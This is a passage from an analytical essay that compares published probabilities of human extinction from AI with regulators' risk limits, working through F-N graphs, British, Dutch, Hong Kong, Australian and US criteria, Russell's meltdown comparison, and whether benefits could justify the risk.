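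Individual risk leaves out how many people would die at once, so regulators add a second test, a limit on societal risk. HSE notes that a risk can be low for each person and still be unacceptable in total, as the public reaction to a railway disaster can show. TU Delft gives the example of a dike ring, an area of low-lying land enclosed by flood defences. With β at 0.1 and a 10% chance of dying in a flood, the individual limit allows one flood in 10,000 years, whether the flood would kill five people or 5,000. By the same rule, human extinction, with a 100% chance of dying, would have to be only ten times as rare as the flooding of a single dike ring. In TU Delft's example, the individual limit is the strictest test only where a flood would kill between one and ten people. Where it would kill many more, the societal limit is stricter, and the permitted probability falls with the square of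 the number of deaths.

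## Placing extinction on an F-N graph

Regulators usually express a limit on societal risk as a line on an F-N graph. To test a hazard against it, an engineer lists the accidents the hazard could cause, estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill, and draws the hazard's curve on the same graph. The hazard passes if its curve stays below the line at every number of deaths.

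### Building the curve

Suppose that the engineers at an invented chemical works have found three ways in which it could kill people.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 | 0.005 |
| Fire | 5 | 0.0008 |
| Toxic cloud | 40 | 0.0001 |

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. All three accidents kill at least one person, so F(1) is the sum of the three frequencies, 0.0059 per year. Only the fire and the cloud kill two or more, so F is 0.0009 from N = 2 to N = 5. Only the cloud kills six or more, so F is 0.0001 from N = 6 to N = 40 and zero above that. The graph is a staircase going down to the right. It can never go up, because an accident that kills at least six people also kills at least five.

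Adding up F(N) for every N gives the expected deaths per year. For the works, the sum is

1 × 0.0059 + 4 × 0.0009 + 35 × 0.0001 = 0.013

Multiplying each accident's frequency by its death toll gives the same total, 0.005 + 0.004 + 0.004. This is because the sum of the F(N) values includes the toxic cloud's frequency 40 times, once in each value from F(1) to F(40). The potential loss of life can therefore be calculated from an F-N curve.

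### The floor under the curve

Suppose the works could also cause human extinction, at the running example's rate of 6.9 x 10^-4 per year. F(N) is the rate of events that kill at least N people, and extinction would kill all 8.3 billion, so the extinction rate must be added to F(N) for every N up to 8.3 billion.

| N | F(N) for the works alone | F(N) with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0059 | 0.0066 |
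| 2 to 5 | 0.0009 | 0.0016 |
| 6 to 40 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 41 to 8.3 billion | 0 | 0.0007 |

The extinction rate sets the minimum height of the whole curve. Smaller disasters can raise the curve above this minimum, but only a lower chance of extinction can reduce the minimum itself. Extinction also accounts for almost all the expected deaths. Summing 6.9 x 10^-4 over 8.3 billion values of N gives the 5.8 million deaths a year found earlier, and the three ordinary accidents add 0.013 deaths a year.

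Some estimates that are awkward to convert into expected deaths fit easily on an F-N graph. F counts events with N or more deaths, so the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate for a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's people sets a minimum for F at every N up to 830 million.

The floor also lets analysts test a risk of extinction against limits written for much smaller accidents. If a regulator allows a site to have an accident that kills 50 or more people at most once in 5,000 years, a site with an annual probability of causing extinction above 1 in 5,000 exceeds the limit. This test assumes only that extinction is at least as bad as 50 deaths, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much worse it is.

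### The British and Dutch lines

Most limit lines have the form

F = C / N^a

where C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with one or more deaths, and a sets how steeply the limit falls as the toll rises. With both axes logarithmic, this is a straight line with a slope of -a.

HSE's general framework contains only one point of this kind. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that HSE regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it would happen more than once in 5,000 years. One point doesn't determine a line. The slope came later, in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, instructions for inspectors of major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn. They assumed a slope of -1, which makes C equal to 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. The British line is therefore

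F = 10^-2 / N

A parallel line 100 times lower marked the top of the broadly acceptable region.

The Dutch line for industrial installations, as TU Delft gives it, starts lower and falls faster:

F = 10^-3 / N^2

Without extinction, the invented works passes the British test at every N but fails the Dutch test at every step of its curve. At 40 deaths, the frequency of its toxic cloud is 40% of the British limit and 160 times the Dutch limit.

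Extinction alone gives a flat curve at 6.9 x 10^-4 per year, which compares with the two lines as follows.

| N | British limit | Running example as a multiple | Dutch limit | Running example as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 0.07 | 10^-3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 10^-3 | 0.7 | 10^-5 | 69 |
| 50 | 2 x 10^-4 | 3.5 | 4 x 10^-7 | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 10^-5 | 69 | 10^-9 | 690,000 |
| 8.3 billion | 1.2 x 10^-12 | 6 x 10^8 | 1.5 x 10^-23 | 5 x 10^19 |

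The running example fails both tests without any extrapolation. Its frequency is 3.5 times HSE's limit at 50 deaths, the only point HSE published, and 69 times the Dutch limit at 10 deaths. If all the danger falls between 2031 and 2040, the frequency rises to about 26 times HSE's limit during that decade.

A site whose risk crosses either line does not automatically have to close. Dutch authorities use their line as a reference and have to justify allowing a risk on either side of it. The British guidance called the region above its line "uncomfortably high", but said HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in a risk that was excessive only for society as a whole. Operators were meant to take low-cost measures voluntarily and make bigger changes when they replaced old plant. In the United States, *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter from the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal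 agency that runs many of the dams in the western states, describes such lines as guidelines, not strict criteria, because estimates of risk are only approximate.

### Extending the lines to 8.3 billion deaths

The last row of the table comes from putting 8.3 billion deaths into formulas that engineers use for explosions and gas clouds. The British formula allows extinction once in about 830 billion years, roughly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch formula is 83 billion times stricter.

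Most of that gap comes from the lines' different slopes. At one death, the Dutch limit is ten times lower than the British one. Each time N grows tenfold, the British limit falls by a factor of 10 and the Dutch by a factor of 100, so the gap also grows tenfold. This happens almost ten times between one death and 8.3 billion. The limits are already 10,000 times apart at 1,000 deaths, a toll that a bad industrial accident could reach. Extending the lines from there to 8.3 billion deaths widens the gap by a further factor of 8.3 million.

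How often a line through HSE's point allows extinction depends heavily on the line's slope. With a slope of -2 instead of -1, the line still allows 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, but it allows extinction 166 million times less often. At 1,000 deaths, the two lines differ only by a factor of 20. Engineers choose a slope because it gives sensible answers for accidents with tens or hundreds of deaths, which tells us very little about whether it gives sensible answers for billions.

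The British multiple of 6 x 10^8, which compares the running example with the British line at 8.3 billion deaths, is the example's 5.8 million expected deaths a year divided by 0.01. On a line with a slope of -1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point, as Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides on the method. For the British line, the product is 0.01 deaths a year. The F-N graph therefore adds only this figure to the calculation, and the figure comes from a judgement about accidents with 50 deaths.

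No regulator chose either of the extrapolated limits, and natural risks alone exceed both. The lower of Kent's figures for extinction by asteroid, 10^-9 per year, is over 800 times the British limit and about 7 x 10^13 times the Dutch one. Nobody could show that a technology met these limits, given the chance of a mistake in the safety argument. The multiples in the last row are arithmetically correct, but a figure like "5 x 10^19 times the Dutch limit" is mostly a result of the exponent used to extrapolate the limit.

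### Where real limits stop

Regulators have handled the high-fatality end of the graph in several ways, and most change the rules at around 1,000 deaths.

Hong Kong comes close to banning installations that could kill more than 1,000 people. The government's 1993 guidelines have a vertical line at 1,000 deaths, which extends down to a frequency of 10^-9 per year, or once in a billion years. An installation that could kill more people is unacceptable unless the frequency of such accidents is below that level, which two officials, Hung and Lee (2020), describe as effectively non-credible in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Hazard to Human Life Assessment*, written for a particular project, applies the same cut-off. The city has nearly 7,000 people per square kilometre of land, and the rule is meant to keep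 hazardous plants away from crowded districts and new housing away from the plants.

A cut-off of this sort depends on assessors quantifying very unlikely disasters, because an accident that nobody has quantified is missing from the F-N curve, however many people it would kill. In 2002 Hong Kong's environmental regulator approved a fuel depot for the airport. The assessment had identified that the sudden loss of a full tank could send fuel over the containment wall and kill people in a nearby steel mill, but the assessors thought this so unlikely that they did not quantify it. The mill's owner lost twice in court before winning in the Court of Final Appeal in 2006, which quashed the permit.

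In 1994, by contrast, the Australian National Committee on Large Dams adopted the line F = 10^-3/N for existing dams but made it horizontal once it fell to 10^-6 per year. It raised this floor to 10^-5 in 2003. The line reaches the new floor at 100 deaths, so a dam that could drown 10,000 people has the same limit as one that could drown 100. For new dams, the line and the floor are both ten times lower. The committee admitted that the floors had no precedent and called them its judgement of "the lowest risks that can be realistically assured" with existing technology and methods of estimating risk. Many old dams could never meet the standard of a modern one, so the alternative to accepting the floor was to abandon them.

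If the floor for existing dams were applied to extinction, it would permit a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing everyone, or 83,000 expected deaths a year. That is absurd as a limit for extinction, but the committee was deciding what to do about existing structures that people relied on for water. The running example exceeds even this floor by a factor of 69.

American regulators rely on judgement rather than a line on the graph for risks with very high death tolls and very low probabilities. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016), which apply to the hydroelectric dams under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, use a line that falls from 10^-3 per year at one death to 10^-6 at 1,000. If a dam could kill 1,000 people or more but has less than a one in a million chance per year of doing so, the commission reviews the project's benefits and risks, critically examines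 how much confidence the estimate deserves, and expects full compliance with its essential engineering guidelines. The US Army Corps of Engineers singles out the same combination of toll and probability in its guidance on levees (USACE, 2019).

The New South Wales dam safety committee had given two reasons for treating such dams as a special case: the loss of more than 1,000 lives would be a catastrophe on an international scale, and nobody could have much confidence in an estimated probability below 1 in 100,000 per year. Both reasons apply more strongly to extinction. However, the running example would not qualify for the American review because its rate is nearly 700 times too high, so it falls in the ordinary unacceptable region.

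Stanley and colleagues draw HSE's line only from 1 to 1,000 deaths, as do Nicholls and Smith (2020) in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*. Judging from its figures, HSE's inspector guidance seems to have used the same end point. It puts the boundary of the uncomfortably high region at a potential loss of life of 75,000, and the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at 520. The text gives no unit beside these figures, but they are too large to be deaths per year at a chemical works. They fit if the unit is a millionth of a death per year and the upper and lower lines end at 1,000 and 100 deaths. Adding up 10^-2/N, the upper line, for every N from 1 to 1,000 gives 0.0749 expected deaths a year, or about 75,000 millionths. Adding up 10^-4/N, the lower line, from 1 to 100 gives 519 millionths. The different end points would also explain why the boundaries are 144 times apart when HSE meant the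 lines to be 100 times apart.

If that reading is right, HSE's inspectors were told to treat at most 0.075 expected deaths a year as tolerable for one site. Extending the line to 8.3 billion deaths would raise this limit only to 0.23, because each tenfold increase in N adds the same small amount. The running example's 5.8 million expected deaths a year are about 77 million times the 0.075 limit.

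At 1,000 deaths, every one of these rules still gives a limit, which makes it the best place to compare them.

| Rule | Yearly limit at 1,000 deaths | Running example as a multiple | Larger tolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| British line for chemical sites | 10^-5 | 69 | The graph ends |
| Australian existing dams, 2003 | 10^-5 | 69 | The limit stays the same |
| Australian new dams, 2003 | 10^-6 | 690 | The limit stays the same |
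| FERC, 2016 | 10^-6 | 690 | Individual review if rarer than 10^-6 |
| Dutch line for industry | 10^-9 | 690,000 | The formula keeps falling |
| Hong Kong, 1993 | 10^-9 | 690,000 | Below 10^-9, treated as non-credible |

The rules differ by a factor of 10,000, but the running example exceeds all of them. For a single comparison between extinction and an F-N limit, this range is better to quote than the figures for 8.3 billion.

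### The dispute over scale aversion

The slope of a limit line sets how much rarer an accident must be as its death toll rises. TU Delft calls a line with a slope of -1 risk neutral, since an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A line with a slope of -2 is scale-averse because it requires the larger accident to be 100 times rarer.

The usual argument for scale aversion, which HSE made about nuclear accidents, is that people take a single disaster more seriously than scattered deaths. In the Bureau of Reclamation's example, an airliner crash would be international news, while the same number of deaths in separate road crashes would go largely unnoticed. The Bureau's chapter adds that legislation usually follows if large accidents happen more often than society is willing to tolerate, as it did for American dams. The Australian committee lists the psychological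 effect of many deaths on the victims' community among the harms that are hard to measure.

Damage to a community is a harm beyond the deaths themselves, so a regulator has reason to count it. But news coverage mainly shows what people notice, and they may notice a plane crash because it is rare. If a government spent more to prevent a death in a disaster than a death on the road only because disasters get more coverage, more people would die in total.

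A slope of -2 also implies a very strong aversion to accidents with many deaths. It treats the harm of an accident as proportional to the square of the number of deaths, so each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts 1,000 times as much as a death on its own. Each death in an extinction would count 8.3 billion times as much. A person can think extinction is far worse than the sum of its deaths without believing that the multiplier should equal the population.

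HSE moved away from scale aversion. According to its inspector guidance, recent research had questioned using an explicit mathematical formula for scale aversion, so HSE preferred potential loss of life (expected deaths). The inspectors' software still calculated an older index, but the guidance told them to base their judgements on expected deaths. The slope of -1 in HSE's F-N line is consistent with this.

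A more fundamental criticism applies to limit lines of any slope. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines are inconsistent and can give unreasonable conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) summarise the proof in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. If C(N) is the limit at N deaths, a hazard passes when F(N)/C(N) is at most 1 for every N, so the verdict depends only on the largest value of that ratio.

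This can lead a regulator to reject the safer of two sites. Suppose one site's curve is 10% below the British line from 1 to 1,000 deaths. It passes, with 0.067 expected deaths a year. At a second site, only one kind of accident is possible, which would kill 50 people and is expected once in 4,500 years. The second site fails, although its expected toll of 0.011 deaths a year is a sixth of the first site's.

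The inconsistency appears when a regulator considers two hazardous systems together. Evans and Høj take the limit C(N) = 1/N. One system has an accident that kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 per year, and the other has an accident that kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01 per year. Each just touches the limit, so each is just tolerable. It would be reasonable to double the limit to 2/N for the pair and expect the pair to be just tolerable too. But the pair's frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11 per year, against a limit of 0.2, and its frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths is 0.01, against a limit of 0.02. The pair therefore reaches at most 55% of its limit.

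If both accidents become 1.5 times as frequent, the F-N limits give contradictory decisions. Each system is at 1.5 times its own limit, so a regulator who looked at them separately would refuse both. Together, their frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is only 0.165 a year, against a limit of 0.2, so the same regulator would approve the pair, even though only the grouping has changed. A limit on expected deaths can't produce this contradiction. Each system has 1.5 expected deaths a year, against a limit of 1, and the pair has 3, against a limit of 2, so the regulator would refuse them either way.

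Evans and Verlander propose minimising "expected disutility", the average harm from accidents. To calculate it, one assigns a harm to each possible death toll, multiplies that harm by the toll's frequency, and adds up the results. If harm is simply the number of deaths, this gives the potential loss of life. But someone who considers a single disaster worse than the same number of scattered deaths can assign it a greater harm and still get consistent verdicts. Their proof therefore counts against drawing a line on a graph, but it doesn't show whether scale aversion is right.

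A defender of limit lines can reply that the inconsistencies are modest. Grouping two systems can change the worst ratio by at most a factor of two, and grouping ten by at most a factor of ten, which is smaller than the error in many risk estimates. Regulators can also add a second test. FERC, for example, applies an F-N line and also limits a dam's expected deaths to 0.001 a year. A dam whose F-N curve lay just under the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths would have about 0.007 expected deaths a year and fail the second test.

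The contradiction can't arise among hazards that would all cause the same number of deaths, because their ratios to the limit are highest at the same N. If ten AI developers impose equal risks of extinction and no other risks, and the group's limit on an F-N graph is ten times each developer's, then the group meets its limit exactly when each developer does. The difficulty is deciding whether the group's limit should be ten times as high.

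### A limit for one site or for the whole world

Nicholls and Smith stress that HSE's criteria are for judging the risk of one facility, and that comparing a single possible accident with them is meaningless without an adjustment. According to Stanley and colleagues, the industry's rule of thumb is to give each accident a tenth of the site's limit, assuming there may be ten of similar size. By that rule, an extinction risk that was one of ten dangers at a site would be 35 times its share of HSE's limit at 50 deaths.

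The Dutch have a method for getting from a national limit to one for a single site. TU Delft gives a formula that shares out the flood committee's limit on expected deaths plus three standard deviations:

C = (100β / (k√M))^2

where M is the number of independent installations, k is the strength of risk aversion, usually 3, and β is the allowance for voluntary risks. The resulting line has a slope of -2. With 1,000 installations and a β of 0.03, C comes out at 10^-3, which reproduces the Dutch line for industry. With about 100 dike rings and a β of 0.1 it is 0.11, about 110 times as lenient. The limit for one site thus depends on how many others there are.

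Extinction doesn't fit either case very well. If AI is the only hazard of its kind, M is 1, and with a β of 0.03 the constant rises to 1, which makes the limit 1,000 times higher than the one for industrial plants. At 8.3 billion deaths, the running example would still exceed this limit by a factor of about 5 x 10^16, compared with about 5 x 10^19 for the industrial limit.

A worldwide limit changes the comparison at 50 deaths much more. Suppose the world has a million hazardous sites and each is allowed to reach the British line. Their combined limit is 10^4/N, which allows 200 accidents a year with 50 or more deaths. An extra 6.9 x 10^-4 per year would be negligible beside that total. The running example would stay within the combined limit up to about 14 million deaths and exceed it by a factor of nearly 600 at 8.3 billion.

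The argument that extinction risk exceeds the limit at 50 deaths, without extrapolation, therefore works only if one applies the limit for a single site. That is reasonable if one company or project creates the risk. HSE's point limits the chance of killing at least 50 people that one operator may impose on others, and an operator isn't allowed a higher chance because its accident would also kill people in other countries. Whether the point applies to the combined risk from an entire industry is less clear, since nobody expects all the chemical works in Britain to share one site's limit.

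Applying an F-N limit separately to each developer creates the same problem as it does with individual risk. If ten developers each contributed a tenth of the running example's rate, each would be at only about a third of HSE's limit at 50 deaths, but still at seven times the British line at 1,000 deaths. That they would all endanger the same people is a reason to make them share a single limit, as the separate accidents at one chemical works do.

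## How far AI estimates exceed the limits, and whether the comparison is fair

Three estimates span much of the published opinion on extinction from AI. The low one is 0.38% by 2100, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament. The middle one is the running example. The high one is more than 10% within a decade, the view of Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as reported by Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. At constant rates, these come to 5.1 x 10^-5, 6.9 x 10^-4 and at least 1.05 x 10^-2 per year. The table divides each rate by the main limits. A figure below 1 means the estimate is within the limit.

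| Measure | Limit | Per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | British, workers | 10^-3 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Individual risk | British, public | 10^-4 | 0.5 | 7 | 105 |
| Individual risk | British advice on new housing | 10^-5 | 5 | 69 | 1,050 |
| Individual risk | British "broadly acceptable", Dutch factories | 10^-6 | 51 | 690 | 10,500 |
| F-N, normal range | HSE's point at 50 deaths | 2 x 10^-4 | 0.26 | 3.5 | 53 |
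| F-N, normal range | British line at 1,000 deaths | 10^-5 | 5 | 69 | 1,050 |
| F-N, normal range | FERC's line at 1,000 deaths | 10^-6 | 51 | 690 | 10,500 |
| F-N, normal range | Dutch line at 1,000 deaths | 10^-9 | 51,000 | 690,000 | 11 million |
| F-N, extrapolated | British line at 8.3 billion deaths | 1.2 x 10^-12 | 4 x 10^7 | 6 x 10^8 | 9 x 10^9 |
| F-N, extrapolated | Dutch line at 8.3 billion deaths | 1.5 x 10^-23 | 4 x 10^18 | 5 x 10^19 | 7 x 10^20 |

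The high estimate exceeds every limit in the table, and the running example exceeds all but the British limit for workers. Whether the low estimate exceeds the limits depends on the measure. It is half the British limit for the public and about a quarter of HSE's limit at 50 deaths. But the British line falls as the death toll rises, so the low estimate exceeds it above about 200 deaths. It exceeds the Dutch line above five deaths.

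The low estimate is within the individual risk limit, even though it amounts to about 430,000 expected deaths a year among 8.3 billion people, more than a third of the number killed on the world's roads each year.

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is within the limits if the risk is spread evenly until 2100. But if all of it fell between 2031 and 2040, the yearly risk in that decade would be nearly four times the limit for the public and almost twice HSE's limit at 50 deaths. The 0.38% is also a median, and a mean about twice as high would put the superforecasters over the limit for the public. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median.

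The pass at 50 deaths also assumes that AI causes no smaller disasters. F counts every event with 50 or more deaths, and extinction uses up a quarter of the allowance, which leaves room for one smaller disaster in about 6,700 years. Franzen worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. HSE's full allowance is one event in 5,000 years, so if AI contributes to attacks that kill at least 50 people more often than that, it fails the test even if the extinction risk is zero.

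### The largest probability each limit allows

The constant-rate formula, P = 1 - e^(-rT), also converts a yearly limit into the largest probability over T years that stays within it. Readers who distrust the published estimates can compare this threshold with their own.

| Limit | Per year | Largest probability by 2100 | Largest probability within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, workers | 10^-3 | 7.1% | 1% |
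| HSE's point at 50 deaths | 2 x 10^-4 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| British, public | 10^-4 | 0.74% | 0.1% |
| British new housing, or British line at 1,000 deaths | 10^-5 | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| Broadly acceptable, or FERC's line at 1,000 deaths | 10^-6 | 0.0074% | 0.001% |
| Dutch line at 1,000 deaths | 10^-9 | 7.4 x 10^-8 | 10^-8 |
| British line, extrapolated | 1.2 x 10^-12 | 9 x 10^-11 | 1.2 x 10^-11 |
| Dutch line, extrapolated | 1.5 x 10^-23 | 1.1 x 10^-21 | 1.5 x 10^-22 |

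Disagreement among forecasters affects the result only for the more lenient limits. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The limit for the public allows 0.74%, so AI would meet it on some of those estimates and exceed it on others. The British advice on new housing allows 0.074%, which is below the whole range. Anyone arguing that AI meets that advice has to defend an estimate less than a third of the experts' lower quartile.

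The extrapolated British line allows about one chance in 11 billion by 2100, far less than any safety argument could establish.

Kent derives an even stricter limit than the British line from a different rule. Britain's radiological protection board required the builders of a nuclear waste site to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below 10^-6 per year. That group typically has between a few and a few hundred people, and the accidents considered would usually kill fewer than ten. Kent therefore reads the policy as forbidding a risk above 10^-6 per year of killing about five people. Extinction would have killed about a billion times as many when he wrote, so a consistent limit would be well below 10^-15 per year. The risk in the running example is about 700 billion times 10^-15 per year.

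Kent's reasoning is equivalent to drawing a line with a slope of -1 through five deaths and 10^-6 per year. That line is 2,000 times lower than HSE's. Both lines start from points in British policy on nuclear and industrial hazards, but how far an AI estimate exceeds the limit depends heavily on which rule one extends.

### Russell's comparison with a nuclear meltdown

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Whitworth quotes his reasoning in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, an interview from late 2025. If the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, Russell said, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million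 times too dangerous to allow".

Multiplying Russell's limits by his ratios gives the risk he had in mind, since 10^-8 × 100,000 and 10^-9 × 1,000,000 both equal 10^-3 per year, or 7.1% by 2100. Whitworth lists estimates, without dates, of 10% from the head of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei. Spread over a century, 10% is almost exactly 10^-3 per year, and 25% is nearly three times that. Russell's ratios are therefore arithmetically correct if one accepts the lowest of these estimates and a horizon of about a hundred years. The running example exceeds his two limits by factors of 69,000 and 690,000.

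Russell's step from meltdown to extinction is harder to justify, though it errs on the lenient side. He makes the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter for an event that would kill millions of times as many people. If a meltdown would kill 1,000 people, the top of the range HSE used for its reference accident, keeping expected deaths constant would require an extinction risk of about 1.2 x 10^-14 per year. That is about 80,000 times lower than the stricter of his limits. At his limits, extinction would account for 8 to 83 expected deaths a year.

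A reactor core can also melt without killing anybody, so the limit on meltdowns doesn't correspond to a particular number of deaths, and no formula can convert it into a limit on extinction. But extinction is at least as bad as a meltdown, so its limit should be no higher than one in ten million per year. The running example is about 6,900 times that limit, and the low estimate is about 510 times. These ratios are smaller than Russell's, but hardly anyone would dispute the premise behind them.

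They still compare a single reactor with the whole world. If 400 reactors each just met the limit, the chance of a meltdown somewhere would be 4 x 10^-5 per year. The running example is 17 times that figure, and the low estimate is only slightly above it.

People also arrive at the two numbers differently. Engineers calculate a reactor's risk by adding up the failures they have thought of, while a forecaster who says 5% is supposed to allow for everything, including surprises and human folly. The difference can be large. At one in ten million per year, 400 reactors running for 40 years would be expected to produce 0.0016 meltdowns, but there has been at least one, at Chernobyl. The Chernobyl reactor wasn't built to that limit, so the accident doesn't prove that the calculations for modern plants are wrong. But a forecaster asked for the real chance of a meltdown, surprises included, would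 probably give a higher figure than the engineers, and that figure would be fairer to compare with a forecast about AI.

Russell has since given a different ratio. In February 2026 he said that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He mentioned company estimates of 10–20% and engineers who had privately told him 60 or 70%. Dividing 10% and 50% by his limit of one in 100 million gives about the same range. If that was the calculation, it divides a probability for an unstated number of years by a limit for one year, which is correct only if the entire risk falls within a single year. If the risk is spread over 74 years, 10% and 50% exceed the limit by factors of about 140,000 and 940,000, so converting to annual risk makes the ratio more than 50 times smaller.

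The estimates he relies on may also be conditional, whereas the figure to compare with a limit is the unconditional risk. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, Russell said the companies admit to a 10%, 20%, 25% or even 50% chance of extinction if they reach their goal of AI that at least matches people in every respect. He put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs arriving before the investment bubble bursts at about 25%. If the conditional risk is 25%, the risk of extinction from the current boom is therefore about 6%. The total risk is higher because he expects somebody to build such systems eventually.

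Russell sometimes bases his limit on natural risks instead of reactors. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes testimony he gave in December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it, he said that the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million per year. His range of 10^-8 to 10^-9 matches Kent's for extinction by asteroid, so the limit doesn't depend on the comparison with a meltdown. A month later, he told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. Zero is a reasonable goal, but it can't serve as a limit because nobody could show that any activity met it.

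### Would the benefits justify the risk?

HSE's tolerable risks are ones that people bear for some benefit, so one could object that comparing AI with safety limits counts the people it might kill and ignores those it might save. Koessler and colleagues define risk as only the likelihood and severity of harm, and consider benefits when deciding how much risk to accept. When HSE set its limit for the public, it had already assumed that the hazard served the wider interest of society. But it was considering hazards like power stations, and a technology that cured most diseases might deserve a higher limit.

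The running example adds 5.8 million expected deaths a year to the 63 million deaths that now occur annually. To offset them, AI would have to reduce the world's death rate by a little over 9%. Advances in medicine could plausibly achieve that, so the size of the expected toll isn't enough to dismiss the objection.

However, the gains would go mainly to older people, while the danger would fall on everyone. Suppose AI cut death rates by 10% at every age. In HSE's older figures for British men, a 60-year-old's yearly risk of death was 1 in 65, so the cut would lower his risk by more than twice as much as the running example raises it. A 20-year-old's risk was 1 in 1,100, so the cut would offset less than a seventh of the added risk. Most of the deaths that medicine prevents are also among old people, who have fewer years left, whereas extinction would kill children too. Counting years of life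 instead of deaths would therefore raise the reduction in death rates needed to break even.

Benefits also have to be compared with what people could have without taking the risk. Russell told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits don't require AI that matches people at everything. His example was the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, which specialists built for one scientific problem. If narrower systems could deliver half the medical gains at little risk, only the other half would count in favour of the dangerous ones. The ALARP duty in British law is similar. It requires an operator to adopt a safer method unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, however useful the plant is.

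A government may be choosing between building such systems now and building them later, when people know better how to control them. If the systems would immediately halve the world's death rate, each year of delay would mean about 32 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by at least 0.38 percentage points. That is about a thirteenth of the risk for someone who puts the probability at 5%, and all of it for someone who puts it at 0.38%.

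If AI would reduce death rates by only 5%, the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by 0.038 percentage points. The decision therefore depends on the extinction probability, the size of the medical benefits and how much safer a delay would make AI. A safety limit doesn't account for how quickly a risk would fall if people waited, so exceeding one is a reason to look for a safer way to proceed, but it isn't enough to decide how long to wait.

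Kent considered the same objection for particle colliders and partly accepted it. He granted that the chance of basic research leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives need not be small compared with 10^-15, so his limit might be too strict. He added that an unforeseen discovery could also do great harm, so the possible benefit supports an experiment only for people who think scientific progress does more good than harm overall.

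He still maintained that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible. The physicists had told the public that the risk was too small to matter, not that it was worth taking. An AI company that accepts a 5% estimate and believes in the benefits can say only that the risk is justified, and it then has to explain who agreed to take it. Russell raised this with Whitworth, asking who had the right to risk human extinction "without asking us".

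Kent also considered the objection that very strict limits would stop progress. He replied that regulators already apply limits of 10^-6 widely, and that nobody had tried very hard to do better. At RHIC, more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bound a great deal. If a strict policy proved impossible to apply consistently, people could reconsider it then. This is persuasive for a collider, because switching it on a year late does little harm. It is weaker for AI if the benefits are as large as its supporters expect, because waiting to find out whether a strict limit is workable could itself lead to many deaths.

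### One developer's limit and the dangers people already face

Most of the limits in the table apply to a single plant or operator, while the estimates cover AI as a whole. Dividing the risk in the running example equally among ten developers brings each within the British limit for the public and HSE's limit at 50 deaths, but each still exceeds the British line at 1,000 deaths.

The objection matters when the excess is small. Against the British limit for the public, it can reverse the result for the running example, but the high estimate would still exceed the limit unless the industry had more than a hundred equal developers. However, all the developers would endanger the same people, so each person's risk is 1 in 1,440 whether one company or ten produce it.

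Some people object instead that humanity already lives with other threats to its existence, so one more is nothing new. Kent calls this the argument of dominant risk and distinguishes several versions. The loosest accepts a new artificial risk if it is smaller than the risks people already face, including nuclear war. A stricter version requires it to be smaller than unavoidable natural risks, and the strictest requires it to be *very* small compared with them. The asteroid test is one of the stricter versions.

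Kent rejects the argument in principle and also doubts that asteroids are unavoidable, since astronomers and engineers have seriously considered ways to deflect them. Even if asteroids are unavoidable, most published AI estimates exceed the limit based on asteroid risk. That limit, 10^-9 per year, allows a probability of about 7 x 10^-8 by 2100, and even the superforecasters' median is about 50,000 times higher. Only the loosest version of the argument, which allows comparison with other human-made dangers, could allow risks this high. Somebody would have to show that nuclear war or another such danger carries a comparable risk of *extinction*, and each dangerous technology would then make the next one easier to excuse.

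A better form of the objection is that AI might reduce other dangers, for example by helping to prevent pandemics. Natural risks are too small for this to matter much. Removing the entire asteroid risk of 10^-8 per year would offset about 1/69,000 of the risk in the running example. To offset the rest, AI would have to prevent human-made catastrophes that were likely to kill everyone and about as probable as the one it might cause.

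### Risk limits in AI rules and company frameworks

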